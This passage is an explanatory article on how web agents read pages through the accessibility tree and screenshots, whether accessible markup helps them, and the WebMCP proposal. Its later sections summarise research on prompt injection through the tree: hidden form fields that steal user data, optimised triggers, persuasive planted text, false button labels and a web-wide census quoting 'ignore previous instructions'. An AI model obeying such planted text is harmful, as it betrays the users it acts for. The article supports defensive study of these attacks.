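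Giving a web agent both the tree and a screenshot is a sensible default. In the WorkArena results, adding the screenshot made the input about a tenth longer and raised the scores of all the stronger models that could use it, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 1.2 points. For GPT-5.1, one screenshot took far fewer tokens than one tree, which casts doubt on the common view that screenshots use more. However, a screenshot covers only the visible part of the page, so the agent may have to scroll.

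These recommendations may already need updating. The newest models in the direct comparisons above are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well behind the models in OS-Omni. If the pattern Enomoto and colleagues found continues, stronger models will gain more from rich input and depend less on a short summary. Better vision would also reduce the tree's advantage in hitting small targets. To test this, researchers would need to run a current model on the same tasks with each format, using the same commands and step limit.

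### Is the tree the "primary data model" of agents?

Google's advice to web developers makes a stronger claim for the accessibility tree than these results support. Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, which explains an automated check for websites, and *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* both call the tree the "primary data model" on which agents rely.

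In another Google guide, *Build agent-friendly websites*, Kulikowski and More give a different account. They write that agents can read a page as a screenshot, as HTML or through the tree, and that modern agents combine these methods. They describe an agent that takes a list of controls from the DOM and the tree, then checks it against a screenshot to understand the layout.

Other companies' products fit this second account better. OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers* says that the company's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, interprets pages with the labels and roles that support screen readers, but it doesn't say that Atlas uses only these. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it struggled with calendars for minutes at a time, as an agent working from screenshots might. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's agent combines screenshots with the DOM and the tree, and that Anthropic's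 computer-use tool relies on screenshots.

The same article says Perplexity's Comet browser combines tree snapshots with "selective vision". As proof, it quotes a sentence that it attributes to a Perplexity paper, but the sentence appears in the abstract of Vardanyan's paper, which describes his own company's agent, so it is not good evidence about Comet.

Chrome's phrase is accurate for tools such as Playwright MCP, which give the model a tree snapshot by default, and for many research agents. It is wrong for agents in general, because some leading ones work mainly or entirely from screenshots. Nobody has published figures on how many agents use each format, and companies can change what their products read without announcing it. A site owner therefore cannot assume that a good accessible name will reach every agent. For example, an agent that works only from screenshots gets an image of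 the arrow button in the newsletter form, but not the button's name in the tree, "Subscribe".

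## Does accessible markup help agents, and do agents give sites a reason to write it well?

An agent that works from the accessibility tree receives the same names, roles and states as a screen reader, including any that are wrong. Accessibility companies, some researchers and parts of the search-marketing trade argue that sites wanting business from agents will therefore have to write better markup, which will also benefit disabled people. This will work only if the same improvements help both agents and disabled people, and if site owners make them on the page that people use instead of building something separate for agents.

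### Which barriers do people and agents share?

The table sorts some common barriers. It is mostly inference from how screen readers and agents receive a page.

| Barrier | Screen reader user | Agent with the tree only | Agent with a screenshot or HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button without a name | Hears only "button" | Gets only "button" | May recognise the icon or a telling class name |
| False role or state | Hears false information | Gets false information | May notice the contradiction |
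| Main content far down the page | Has to listen or jump | Gets it in the same snapshot as the rest | Gets it at once in HTML, but may have to scroll for a screenshot |
| `div` button that ignores the keyboard | May be unable to press it | Can usually click it | Can usually click it |
| Options that appear only after a click | Opens the list and hears them | May not know that they exist | May find them in the HTML |

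Missing names are common in the material that developers use to train and test agents. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded tasks on Android phones, for content descriptions, the names that Android developers write for elements without visible text. Only 57% of the elements that needed a description had one, and for input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 27%. True coverage is probably somewhat higher, because some unlabelled images are decorative and a screen reader can sometimes find a name elsewhere. Counting the hint text inside empty fields raises the figure for inputs to 31%.

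Of the icons people tapped while recording the tasks, 70% had descriptions, compared with 61% of the other icons on the same screens. A test built from these recordings may therefore overstate how well agents would do on the rest of the app. But the study ran no agents, so it didn't measure how much missing descriptions hurt their performance. It found no link between poor labelling on a task's starting screen and the number of steps the task took people.

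In a different study, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave agents 60 everyday computer tasks. The web development site SitePoint reports that the agent completed about 78% under normal conditions, 42% when it could use only the keyboard, and 28% when it could see only a magnified part of the screen. The researchers restricted the agent and didn't change the pages, so the results show that agents are bad at working the way some disabled people have to work, but don't show whether better markup helps. Some writers still cite the study as proof that accessible pages help agents, and a13i's *The Convergence*, an essay on accessibility and agents, wrongly presents it as a comparison between accessible pages and pages with barriers.

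### What happens when someone improves the markup?

In *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, Gao (2026) changed the pages themselves while developing Affora, a set of interface components and design rules for sites that serve both people and agents. The first experiment compared 60 components, such as dropdown menus, date pickers and dialogs, written in plain HTML and with eight popular component libraries. Given the same tasks each time, a mid-tier model completed 91% with plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries.

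This supports W3C's advice to use native elements, but the ranking of the libraries doesn't match their reputation for accessibility. React Aria, which Adobe designed with accessibility as a main aim, came sixth of the eight, at 76%. Agents completed only 3 of 27 attempts with sliders, including 1 of 3 with HTML's own slider, which a screen reader user can move with the arrow keys.

Gao then repaired faulty components in two stages. Correcting what the markup declared about each control raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Exposing more of the available choices and current state then raised it to 90%. The first stage is ordinary accessibility work, but the second only partly overlaps with it. For example, a menu that shows its options when opened can be accessible to a blind person, but an agent planning from one snapshot may miss them.

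Affora's rules therefore favour keeping options on the page all the time. That could make the page worse for screen reader users, who would have more to listen to or skip, though Gao didn't test the designs with people. Confirmation steps may also suit blind and low-vision people better than agents. They made agents take more actions in Gao's tests, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that blind and low-vision people consistently checked their work before committing to an action, and a confirmation step gives them a chance to do so. Gao also warns that the tests did not measure how much safety such a step adds.

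Another experiment compared several ways to help an agent with the same interface. One added ARIA and structured data, which states facts such as a product's price in a form meant for software. Another gave the agent a separate file of written instructions.

| What Gao provided | Main tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The original interface | 46 of 60 | 28 of 33 |
| ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 | 29 of 33 |
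| Instruction file | 60 of 60 | 32 of 33 |
| Affora components | 60 of 60 | 33 of 33 |

Extra ARIA made no real difference here, probably because the failures came from missing choices and states rather than missing labels. Site owners who hope to attract agents may gain nothing by adding attributes to controls that already work.

Gao built those interfaces. In tests on other people's software, rewriting the markup helped only when it was faulty. When Gao deliberately broke some components in Magento, a program for running online shops, the number of tasks agents completed fell from 33 of 216 to 16. Repairing the components brought it back to 34. Rewriting components that had nothing wrong with them made no difference, and agents still completed 7 of 40 tasks. Even with sound markup, agents failed more than four in five tasks.

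In one administration dashboard, vague labels were a large part of the problem. When the agent needed something behind a label that gave no hint of it, its success rate rose from 23% to 64% after the rewrite. When the target was already visible, the rate went from 93% to 90%. Blind people seem to have the same trouble with vague labels, since Power and colleagues recorded many problems with link destinations.

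WebShop, a simulated store, had hidden radio buttons (the round controls for choosing one option). Affora's published rules did not cover hidden radio buttons, and agents completed 9 of 117 tasks with or without those rules. After Gao added a rule for the buttons, agents completed 80 of the 117. A blind shopper would meet the same barrier if the site's way of hiding the buttons also removes them from the accessibility tree.

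All of these results come from one researcher testing his own design system with small and mid-tier models on a low reasoning setting. More capable models might recover from many of these faults unaided, which would reduce the benefit.

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) reports a larger effect. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices, and ran three models ten times on each of five tasks in each version. The agents fully succeeded in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary version and 134 of 150 on the "agent-ready" one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 6.5.

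The study doesn't show that accessibility caused this improvement. The agent-ready shop had more `aria-label` attributes, but it also had product data in separate files, custom attributes giving stock levels, pages of supporting evidence and clearer product information, and Elnaffar and Rashidi did not test these changes separately. The biggest gains came in extracting product details (23% to 100%) and comparing products (17% to 93%), where data files would help most. The ordinary shop embedded its product data in JavaScript. The ten runs of each task also used the same prompt and settings designed to minimise randomness, so they are closer to repeats of five tests than to 150 separate tests.

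### What do OpenAI and Google ask of site owners?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas on October 21, 2025, it told website owners in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that they could add ARIA to make the browser's agent work better on their sites. In a help page, it also told developers to follow ARIA best practices and recommended "descriptive roles, labels, and states" for elements such as buttons, menus and forms.

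Those best practices begin with using native HTML wherever possible, but OpenAI did not mention this. Steve Faulkner, who writes the blog HTML5 Accessibility, looked for OpenAI's guidance on using HTML with Atlas and found none. In his post *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first*, he describes asking ChatGPT instead and getting better advice than the help page gave.

The advice was also short-lived, and site owners who rewrote labels for Atlas did so for a browser that lasted less than ten months. Atlas was due to stop working on August 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and the company moved its browsing agent to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. The old help page's address now leads to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which doesn't mention ARIA.

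*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) found that asking AI coding agents for accessible code can make their ARIA worse. In several runs, agents given general accessibility instructions wrote more descriptive `aria-label` values but left out the words shown on the control. This increased violations of the WCAG rule that a control's name must contain its visible text, a rule that people who use voice control rely on. The paper cites a similar finding by Suh and colleagues that models asked for accessible code used more ARIA and made more ARIA errors.

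Google chose to build a test. Its page checker, Lighthouse, gained a category called "Agentic Browsing" in version 13.3, released in May 2026, according to Zeunert (2026), in *Google Lighthouse Has A New Agentic Browsing Category*. It covers the following:

- **Names.** Every interactive element must have one.
- **Structure.** Roles and parent-child relationships in the tree must be valid.
- **Visibility.** An element that users can operate must not be missing from the tree.
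- **Stability.** The layout should not shift while the page loads, because an agent may click where a button used to be.
- **Agent channels.** If the site has WebMCP tools or an `llms.txt` file (both described below), Lighthouse checks their format.

Lighthouse scores its other categories from 0 to 100, but for the agent category it reports the number of checks passed because, according to Chrome for Developers, standards for agents are still emerging. A site can pass without any features made specially for agents. Zeunert reports that example.com, a nearly empty demonstration page, got 2 out of 2.

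The accessibility checks are a subset of those Lighthouse already ran, so a site that passed them before has nothing new to fix. The checks cannot verify that a name is right, so a button named "cheap shoes best price free delivery" would pass.

Still, the new category could reach developers who ignored the old one. Chrome for Developers also offers tools that let a developer's own AI assistant try to complete tasks on a site and record where it gets stuck. Developers who never test with a screen reader may first notice that the checkout button has no name when they see an agent fail to find it.

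### Will commercial pressure repair the tree?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see reason for hope because the agent industry now needs the same labels that accessibility researchers have asked developers for over the past decade on behalf of screen reader users, and the industry has more money and commercial influence. a13i argues that accessibility has lost budget battles because managers saw disabled customers as a small market, whereas agents shop and book on behalf of everyone. Deque's *For your business to thrive in the agentic AI era* makes a similar case, though Deque sells accessibility services and so benefits if companies believe it.

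Search Engine Journal cites Cloudflare's measurement that bots made 57.2% of requests for web pages in the week to June 5, 2026. That figure includes scrapers and search crawlers, which don't buy anything, and the article doesn't give the share that came from agents working for a customer.

The pressure also depends on a site losing business because of its markup and on its owner finding out. Better models make that loss less likely. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024), an early attempt to do without the tree, set out to build agents that only look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard, and it cited WebAIM's error counts. An agent that recognises a shopping bag icon can buy from a shop that never labelled it, so the shop still makes the sale even though a blind customer's screen reader announces the icon only as "button".

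Bad markup costs money even when the agent succeeds, because a bulky page takes more tokens to read. a13i includes this cost in its economic case for good markup. But the company running the agent pays for the tokens, so the site's owner would be affected only if agents began to avoid expensive pages.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared label coverage with ratings in a 2017 collection of Android apps. Apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions on 17.6% of the elements that needed them, and apps rated below 3.5 had them on 19.4%. Users do not appear to have rewarded good labelling in their ratings. Agents could give developers a stronger reason to label elements well, but only if they fail on poorly labelled apps that sighted people can use.

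In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Adrian Roselli expects this pressure to do harm because ARIA will be misused as alternative text has been. Alternative text describes images for people who can't see them, but search engines read it too, and for decades some marketers have filled it with keywords to rank higher. Once site owners believe that agents read ARIA, they have the same reason to fill `aria-label` with sales copy. The page would look the same to a sighted owner, but a screen reader user would have to listen to the sales copy on every link.

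Roselli writes that he has already seen keywords stuffed into `aria-label`, but he gives no examples or count. The history of alternative text makes his prediction plausible. At a July 2026 meeting of a W3C accessibility group, one participant also warned that site owners might stuff ARIA with text meant for agents (W3C, *APA Weekly Teleconference*, draft minutes, 2026).

In a later post, *∪ of Target Audiences (Accessibility, SEO, AEO/GEO)*, Roselli (2026) objects to agencies that sell accessibility work as "AI-ready". He draws accessibility and optimisation for AI as circles that do not overlap, although each overlaps with search optimisation. This is a fair description of motives, since an agency paid to make a site work for agents will stop once it does. But it goes too far in separating the work itself, because Gao's first round of repairs corrected the information that controls expose,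 which screen reader users also need.

Neither side has shown what sites are doing. a13i and Search Engine Journal name no site that repaired its markup because of agents, and Roselli doesn't measure how common stuffing is. WebAIM's latest scan, in February 2026, found more errors than the year before, but it ran only four months after OpenAI's advice and before Google's audit existed. A better test would track the names of links and buttons on a fixed set of sites, starting before October 2025. Stuffing would show up as longer `aria-label` values that share fewer words with the visible text, and real repairs as fewer controls without names.

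For now, misguided labelling is a better-documented risk than deliberate label stuffing. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, coding agents were told to make pages more accessible, but some of their labels made the pages less accessible.

### Should agents have a channel of their own?

Two proposals would give agents another place to look, so site owners would have less reason to put sales copy in ARIA.

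The simpler one is `llms.txt`, a text file at a site's main address that summarises the site for AI models and links to its important pages. An agent can learn from it what a company sells, but can't click anything in it. Lighthouse checks only whether the file has a main heading, some links and a reasonable length. Zeunert notes that few AI tools use it so far. Like any separate copy, it can also stop matching the site.

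A written guide can work if the agent reads it, as Gao's instruction file showed. But it is easier to write "the export option is under the third menu" in a file than to give the menu a sensible name, and the file helps the agent find the option without making the menu any clearer to disabled users.

WebMCP is more ambitious. It lets a web page offer an agent "tools", which are actions with a name, a description and a list of the information they need. According to notes by a W3C Community Group, Google's Chrome team released an early preview on February 10, 2026. W3C has not adopted it as a standard. There are two ways to define a tool. The declarative way adds attributes to an ordinary form:

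```html
<form toolname="subscribe"
      tooldescription="Sign up for the monthly newsletter">
  <label for="mail">Email address</label>
  <input id="mail" name="email" type="text" required>
  <button>Subscribe</button>
</form>
```

The browser works out from the form's own fields that the tool needs an email address. The imperative way uses JavaScript, as in this simplified example:

```js
navigator.modelContext.registerTool({
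  name: "addToCart",
  description: "Add a product to the shopping cart",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { productId: { type: "string" } }
  },
  execute: ({ productId }) =>
    fetch("/cart/add/" + productId, { method: "POST" })
});
```

This tool sends the order straight to the shop's server without using the "Add to cart" button, so it works even if the button has no accessible name or doesn't respond to the keyboard.

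Osman (2026), in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, worries that WebMCP tools remove a reason for shops to fix broken buttons. A broken button that stops agents loses the shop sales, but an agent with a tool can complete the sale without the button. Osman notes that the specification's own example works this way, and compares such tools with the separate "accessible versions" that some sites used to offer, which their owners neglected because most visitors used the main site.

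Shops are also likely to find tools attractive. In Gao's tests, agents with tools similar to WebMCP's completed all 55 tasks for which tools existed. Gao tested the other methods on a different set of tasks, so the comparison isn't fair, but a shop that sees such results may well put its budget into tools before it spends anything on markup.

WebKit, the team behind the engine in Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes its reasons. WebKit argues that if an agent finds a site hard to use, the page's semantics are at fault, and the fix belongs in HTML and ARIA, where it also benefits people. It regards an agent acting for a user as a kind of assistive technology, which sites should not treat differently from the user. It also objects to a statement in the proposal that WebMCP is not meant for accessibility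 technology. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft now lists assistive technologies among the software that can call WebMCP tools, which answers part of this objection, at least in the draft's wording.

An example from W3C TAG's *Incubation*, a record of discussions in W3C's technical review group, fits WebKit's view. A participant said that an agent asked to write an email may put everything, including the subject line, into the body, and that WebMCP would let the site identify each field. But correct labels already identify the fields for both the agent and a blind person writing the email.

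Markup can't express everything, though. Osman, who agrees with much of WebKit's argument, gives the example of booking a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants. The accessibility tree can list an origin field, a date picker and a passenger counter, but it can't represent the booking as a single task the way a tool can. Such tools could help disabled people directly. Osman cites Léonie Watson, a screen reader user who chairs W3C's board, on an AI assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and add them to her basket by voice. She has had few other ways to shop for clothes independently.

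In July, the W3C accessibility group discussed whether WebMCP's information should go into the accessibility tree. One member asked if that might make overlays more useful. The chair replied that the tree should represent the user interface, and that mixing in data for agents would create too much risk. The group was considering a comment to that effect. A member also asked whether sites would add hidden forms just for agents, which could clutter the tree for everyone else.

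A separate channel for agents would spare screen reader users from hearing text written for agents, but only if agents use it. Many agents would still read the accessibility tree on sites without tools, and a marketer could fill both the tree and the tools with keywords. In *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, a mailing-list discussion, an accessibility developer raises the concern that separation also makes it easier to neglect the page itself. Even well-meaning site owners often fail disabled users because checking a second way of using the site takes extra work, and a third way for agents would need checking too.

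The declarative form of WebMCP avoids much of this because the tool and the person use the same fields. Osman would extend this to JavaScript tools by requiring each one to correspond to a real control in the accessibility tree. The shop's `addToCart` tool would then need a working "Add to cart" button. As Osman admits, browsers could enforce that the button exists but not that it is well made, so the shop could still give it a useless name.

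## How can an attacker mislead an agent through the tree, and how often does it happen?

Anyone who contributes content to a page can put text in its accessibility tree, including attackers who want to deceive an agent. Attackers can plant instructions that the model may follow in a name, a description or visually hidden text. They can also give a control a false label, so that the agent presses the wrong button while trying to do what its user asked. Researchers have tested planted instructions many times, but there is very little direct evidence on false labels. Researchers have also counted planted instructions on the public web and found that most are in places that never reach the tree.

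### Why does a model obey text on a page?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coat, and someone has posted a malicious review of it. The snapshot might include these lines:

```
ref=11 heading "Wool coat"
ref=12 text "Choose a size before adding to basket"
ref=13 text "Warm, and true to size"
ref=14 text "(the attacker's instruction)"
ref=15 button "Add to basket"
```

The shop wrote line 12 and two customers wrote lines 13 and 14, but the snapshot doesn't show who wrote each line. The model reads these lines and the user's request as one run of text, so it has to infer from wording and context whose instructions to follow. It can't ignore every instruction on the page, because it needs some of them, such as line 12. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) points out that ARIA labels often describe what a form is for, so an agent that ignored them would work less well.

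Attackers hide such text mainly so that sighted people won't notice it. White, tiny or covered text enters the tree as ordinary text, and the model gets no sign that it is invisible on screen. A screen reader would read this text aloud, so a blind visitor may be the first person to notice the attack.

### From persuasive labels to optimised triggers

Liao and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests on agents that fill in forms. Their agent, SeeAct, first described its next action from a screenshot, then used the page's HTML to pick the element. The test used 177 steps in which the agent had to enter personal information, such as a name or an email address, on saved copies of real websites. The researchers added an invisible field to each page, with text that labelled it as the right place for the information. In some versions, this text was in an `aria-label`. The attack succeeded if the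 agent typed the user's details into the added field.

The most successful version placed a near copy of the real field close to the original and fooled GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, in 70% of the steps. Averaged over eight positions on the page, the copied field succeeded 38% of the time. A separate form succeeded about as often with its message in an ARIA label (44%) as with the message in ordinary text (45%).

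The researchers also tried to steal the user's whole request, which might reveal the dates and destination of a trip. This never worked with invisible text, because the model used the screenshot to decide what to type. When they made the text faintly visible, the attack worked up to 16% of the time. An attack placed in one format can therefore fail because the model reads another at the crucial step.

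The attacker in this study controls the page's code, so they could record what anyone types into a form without deceiving an agent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the new danger is the theft of the full request, which users never type into the page. The 70% figure shows how easily the model was misled, but an attacker with that much control would gain little from this version of the attack.

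SeeAct read HTML. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree*, attacked an agent that read the tree. It ran in BrowserGym and used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Instead of writing persuasive sentences, they used an algorithm to search for a "trigger", a string of text that makes the model produce a particular command. The algorithm repeatedly swaps tokens in the string and keeps the changes that make the command more likely. For a trigger that works whatever the user has asked for, it minimises this sum over many requests:

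```
− Σ log p(command | text before, trigger, text after)
```

Johnson and colleagues searched for one trigger for each of five real websites, using 25 user requests per site. One trigger was meant to make the agent click an advertisement, and another to make it close the browser tab. They then tested each trigger on 200 requests, and the lowest success rate on any site was 83%. The triggers failed more often when the request had one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page.

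They also searched for a trigger that would make the agent send login details to an attacker. They developed it on eight login pages and tried it on 11 others. The agent leaked a username or password on six of the 11 (55%), and both on three. In this scenario, a malicious browser extension inserts the trigger, but an extension that can change a login page could usually read the password directly.

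The search for these triggers requires access to the model's internal calculations, which attackers have for Llama because Meta publishes the model, but not for models that companies keep private. The triggers failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on Llama 2 and Mistral models. Some also named an element by its number in the snapshot, so they would probably stop working if a change to the page shifted the numbers.

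### Persuasion in plain language

Attacks written in ordinary sentences transfer between models much better. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The agents received only the accessibility tree. Each model ran 630 trials, one for each pairing of 18 everyday tasks with 35 attack texts. Each text replaced something a user of the site could edit, such as the location of a calendar event, and contained a button or link. The attack succeeded if the agent clicked that button or link.

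| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

The average attack success rate was 25%. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate may not mean that it resists attacks, since an agent that fails at most tasks has fewer chances to be misled. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, so an attacker could develop them on the strongest model and expect most of them to work on weaker ones.

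Small details, such as the type of element and the wording, made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. In a controlled test on the Gmail copy, GPT-OSS-120B clicked 46% of the attackers' buttons but only 6% of their links. Buttons and links differ in the tree mainly by role. Judging by the paper's counts, texts that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded in about 15% of trials, while texts with invented reasoning steps succeeded in about 30%.

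References to the user's task can also help an attacker. When Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text in one set of attacks to mention the calendar event the user had asked about, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *Mind the Web* against four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They disguised instructions as helpful notes in comments and other page content, and reported success rates of 80% to 100% for attacks such as leaking passwords or switching on a camera. These rates come from nine attacks designed around what particular agents could do, so they are not comparable with the 25% average across a fixed set of texts.

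Tests with fixed attack texts probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes a program that watches an agent do an ordinary task, finds the parts of the page that influence it most, and writes an attack for one of them. If the attack fails, the program analyzes the failure and tries again. It found 44 attacks on four web applications. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. This count doesn't measure the share of attempts that worked, but it shows that an agent that resists one text may fall for a revised one.

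### Does a screenshot expose hidden text?

A model given both the tree and a screenshot could, in principle, detect a sentence that appears only in the tree. Korgul and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without a screenshot. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone (8.7%) and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added (10.5%).

The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out an effect from screenshots. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 10. The agent also completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks. More importantly, the attack text replaced text that people could see on the page, so there was no mismatch for the screenshot to reveal.

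*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested text that was only in the tree. The researchers built an Android app that displayed harmless content but had an extra instruction in its accessibility information. The user asked for a summary of the visible content, while the hidden instruction told the agent to open the phone's settings and report its build number. The researchers tried this with two open models in two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use.

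| Framework and input | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, tree only | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MobileRun, tree and screenshot | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mobile-Use, tree and screenshot | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In MobileRun, the hidden instruction succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without a screenshot and 16 of 20 with one. Across all the attacks in the study, most of which used visible text, screenshots lowered the success rate in three of four comparisons, in one case from 89% to 62%. Screenshots sometimes helped, then, but apparently not by exposing hidden text. A likely reason is that the model used the screenshot as extra information about the page without checking it against the tree.

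Hidden text was about as effective as visible text. In MobileRun, a visible instruction in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 60% with Qwen, while a hidden instruction succeeded in 95% and 65%. Counting only completed attacks can miss cases where the agent started to follow the instruction. With Qwen in Mobile-Use, the agent reported the build number in only two of five trials with hidden text, but it took at least one step towards doing so in four.

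The study has only five trials for each combination of model and setup, and the researchers warn that settings pages left open from earlier trials could have made later attacks easier. A build number is harmless, and a model might be more careful with a password. A trial counted as a success if the number appeared in the agent's answer or logs, even though nobody sent it to an attacker.

An agent that stopped using the tree would avoid text that exists only there, but it would still face attacks visible on the screen. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested such attacks on mobile agents by placing them in user-generated content, with 1,111 samples in the main test. Every agent tested was vulnerable. Attacks succeeded at least 30% of the time in apps such as Amazon and Facebook, where cards with users' content fill much of the screen, and less often in WhatsApp and Telegram, which mostly display short messages.

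### False labels

An attacker can mislead an agent with a false label, without giving it any instructions. Suppose a travel site has a button that displays "Add insurance" but has the accessible name "Continue without insurance". A user tells an agent to book a flight without insurance. The agent selects the button because its accessible name matches the request, and the harness presses it, which adds the insurance. The model's choice is consistent with the user's request, and software that searches the page for suspicious commands finds none.

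The review writer in the coat example usually could not add a false label, because that requires control over the page's code, which site owners, third-party scripts and browser extensions have. A dishonest site owner could instead make a button that says "No thanks" add the insurance, but that would cheat every visitor, and sighted customers would complain. A false accessible name misleads only those who rely on the tree, including screen reader users as well as agents, and a screenshot taken as evidence would not show it.

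The closest experiment is the one in which Liao and colleagues copied a form field, because the agent took the attacker's copy for the real field. However, the copy also contained a persuasive message, and the published success rates don't separate the effect of the message from that of the copying. Accidental errors provide indirect evidence. In Gao's experiments, agents completed more tasks once faulty components declared the right roles and states. False information in the tree clearly impairs agents, but this doesn't show how often an attacker could use it to cause a particular wrong action.

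In a simple, direct test, researchers could swap the accessible names of opposite buttons, such as "Accept" and "Decline", without changing how the buttons look. They could then run the same agent with the tree, with a screenshot and with both, and count how often it pressed the wrong button. They should also record whether the agent noticed the mistake afterwards, since the next snapshot may show, for example, that insurance is in the basket. Noticing would help less with actions the agent cannot undo, such as sending a payment.

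A screenshot may help more against false labels than against hidden text, because a model that finds a button's position in the image has to look at the button, where the correct words appear. But an agent that chooses its target from the tree doesn't need to look at the button, so adding a screenshot might make no difference.

### How many planted instructions are on the web?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. After review, they classed 12,075 of the matches as real instructions to AI systems. The rest were harmless uses of the same phrases, for example in tutorials about the attack. The real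 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched, and these pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

The team then searched two indexes of internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The additional cases are useful for studying how people write and hide injections, but not for estimating how common injections are, because the team searched these indexes only for pages that matched its phrases.

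In the Common Crawl data, website operators wrote 80.6% of the injections into their own pages. Another 17.6% were in contributed content such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users. An injection like the malicious coat review is therefore rare in this sample, but the sample probably under-represents such posts because Common Crawl misses many social media feeds and pages that require a login.

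The injections also had milder purposes than those in most experiments. The most common text told the AI to return random numbers. About 4,100 injections were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 were meant to make bots reveal themselves, for example by including a set phrase in a job application. Another 1,500 or so were meant to improve the reputation of a product, page or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or the AI's own instructions.

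Many of these texts stay online for a long time. The team found year-old copies of some of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

The true number is higher, because the search found only explicit phrases. It would have missed a fake note offering help with the user's task, like those in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. Common Crawl also generally stores pages as the server sent them, so the archive lacks text that scripts add later, though that text would appear in the accessibility tree.

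### How many would reach the tree?

Most of the 15,387 injections could not affect an agent that reads only the accessibility tree. The right-hand column below is based on the rules for what browsers include in the tree.

| Where the text was | Injections | Does it reach the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | Depends on how the page hides it |
| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | Generally no |
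| Comments in the code | 675 | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | Generally no, apart from eight page titles |

About 70% were outside the ordinary page content. For the injections in HTML elements, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the live pages in Chrome in January 2026. By then, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections had disappeared, and another 86 were on pages that would not load. The team classed 236 of the remaining 2,939 as visible and 2,703 as hidden. Many were hidden by several methods at once, so the counts in the next table overlap.

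| Hiding method | Injections | Does the text stay in the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast or matching colours | 2,397 | Yes |
| Covering by another element | 1,860 | Yes |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 | Yes |
| Extremely small text | 1,358 | Yes |
| Element no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 | Yes |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | No, unless another element refers to it |
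| Clipping | 108 | Yes |
| Placement behind other layers | 29 | Yes |
| Zero opacity | 20 | Yes |
| Large off-screen offset | 20 | Yes |

Only the 281 cases of `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` would normally drop out of the accessibility tree. That leaves about 2,420 hidden injections, or 90% of those hidden in HTML elements. With the 236 visible ones, roughly 2,660 would reach the tree, about 17% of the whole collection. The share would be 28% if all the injections that had disappeared or were on unreachable pages had also been in the tree. Both percentages are approximate because the team did not report checking for `aria-hidden`, and some of the texts were in HTML attributes that browsers do not expose.

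The team also defined "hidden" broadly. It counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, which is WCAG's minimum for ordinary text at level AA. WebAIM finds dozens of failures to meet that minimum on the average home page, and sighted people can read many of them. The team also counted text outside the visible window, which may include passages that a visitor could scroll to. More people may therefore be able to see these injections than the paper suggests, but this doesn't affect the estimate for the tree, which contains the text in either case.

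### How often do models obey them?

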